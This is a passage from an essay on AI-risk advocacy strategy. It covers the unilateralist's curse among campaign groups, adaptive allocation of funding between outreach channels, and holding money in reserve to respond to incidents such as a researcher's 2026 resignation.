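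In their model, each group estimates the action's true value with some random error. If *p* is the chance that one group mistakes a harmful action for a helpful one, and *N* groups decide independently, then

Chance that at least one group acts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the action would do one unit of harm, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each group then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be beneficial. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten. The probability rises even though no group in the model is reckless or biased, because each additional group is another chance for a mistake.

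The groups can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence before anyone acts. Where that is impractical, each can require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad and the errors are as large as before, a group acting alone should act whenever it expects any benefit. With two groups, each should act only if it expects a benefit of at least 0.54 units, and with four groups, at least 1 unit. A group can apply this rule without talking to the others if it knows roughly how many there are.

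Groups can also vote. If five groups consider the harmful action above, there is a 58% chance that at least one acts alone, but a 3% chance that a majority mistakenly approves it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group that can't hold a vote should imagine one, and act only if it thinks most of the others would agree.

The main objection is that many people in history were right to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a rule that adds to this pressure will usually do harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, though they suspect that people remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures.

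The history of AI outreach gives the objection some support. Advocates once kept quiet for fear of starting a race, and in 2020 they might well have voted against public campaigning. Giving every group a veto would be even worse than a vote, because the most pessimistic group would decide, just as the most optimistic one does when any group can act alone.

The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, according to Transformer, while ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence. The two groups could share all their evidence and still disagree about whether to hold a march. Stop AI left PauseAI over civil disobedience, so it would probably not obey a vote against blocking a doorway. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it may be unfair to let a party vote if it won't accept the result.

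Coordination is therefore most useful for the few actions whose harm would fall on everyone, such as a stunt that might frighten bystanders. Before such a stunt, a group could ask ten others to estimate its effect anonymously, and give weight to the median. But the group needn't ask permission to make a video.

### Moving money as results come in

A funder can also keep testing while spending, an approach called adaptive allocation. The funder first tries several channels, then moves money towards those that do well, but keeps trying the others in case the early results were misleading. Statisticians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines without knowing which pays best.

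One common method gives each option a share of the money equal to the current probability that it is the best. In the earlier example, B would start with 40%. If a trial with 70% accuracy gave a good result, B's share would rise to 61%, and if it gave a bad one, the share would fall to 22%. A single trial therefore changes B's funding without ending it or giving B the whole budget.

Online advertisers routinely use methods like this because they learn within hours who clicked. Opinion changes more slowly. A funder that needs three months to run a campaign and a follow-up survey can complete only six rounds in 18 months.

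The results are also noisy. Suppose one channel raises support for limits on AI by two points and another by one, and a funder surveys 1,000 people reached by each. The worse channel will look better about a third of the time. With 10,000 people for each, the chance of this falls to about 8%, but the two surveys would cost around $50,000 in total per round.

When effects are unknown, funders may judge channels by whatever they can count quickly, such as views. They would then move money towards shocking titles and away from anything that takes a year to work. Counting signatures and letters would mislead them less than counting views.

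Early feedback can mislead, as it did at ControlAI. García Martínez recalls that when staff first showed their campaign statement to MPs and parliamentary aides, they heard that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and she sometimes believed it. A funder who adjusted every quarter might have cut the project or removed the word, but more than 100 parliamentarians later signed. She advises asking how many people the feedback comes from, and demanding much more evidence before giving up a central message than a minor one.

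That advice is sensible, but it comes from a campaign that succeeded, and people who persisted with a bad idea rarely write essays about it. A funder can guard against both stopping too early and persisting too long by agreeing at the start how long a project will run before anyone judges it, and what result would end it.

Adaptive allocation works better for money than for people. A foundation can quickly move its budget from marches to videos, but the marchers had their own reasons for joining and may feel betrayed, as Leicht warned. Groups that depend on volunteers also need steady funding, because an organiser who leaves when the money stops may not come back.

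### Money kept ready for incidents

Attention to AI risk tends to rise suddenly. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. Within days, dozens of members of Congress were promoting plans to regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). One adviser told the newspaper that most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher. Wiblin expects future incidents to cause further sudden increases in concern.

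The opportunity was also short, and a campaign that had to spend September raising money would have missed most of it. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported that when Congress returned on 14 September, the House had only four working days before its members left to campaign. No bill was close to passing. The heads of the big AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that month, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

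Whether a campaign should hold money in reserve depends partly on how likely an incident is. Suppose a unit of money returns 1 if the campaign spends it now and 3 if it spends it just after an incident. If no incident comes within a year, the campaign spends the money anyway, but the delay reduces the return to 0.8. Holding the money back is then better if the chance of an incident within the year is above about 9%. If the money would instead be worthless after a year without an incident, as someone with Rodriguez's fears might assume, the chance has to be above a third.

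Recent events suggest that the chance is well above a third. The Hugging Face hack happened in July and the resignation in September. By early December, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for urgent regulation after a cyberattack that used AI hit the Department for Work and Pensions, according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026). The weak point in the calculation is the threefold return, which is an invented figure. The real return might be lower, because news coverage in those weeks already informs people about the danger for free.

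A reserve for responding to news events should pay for what news coverage doesn't provide. Reporters explain what happened, but they seldom tell people which legislator to call or what to ask for. Campaigners could use the money to run advertisements with a specific request, send researchers to brief legislators the same week, or sponsor a creator who can publish within days.

Building mailing lists, getting to know reporters and training organisers all take months, even with money available, so part of the preparation has to happen in quiet periods. It would also help to decide in advance what counts as an incident and who can release the money, since a committee that meets once a quarter probably won't arrange a call before the House adjourns.
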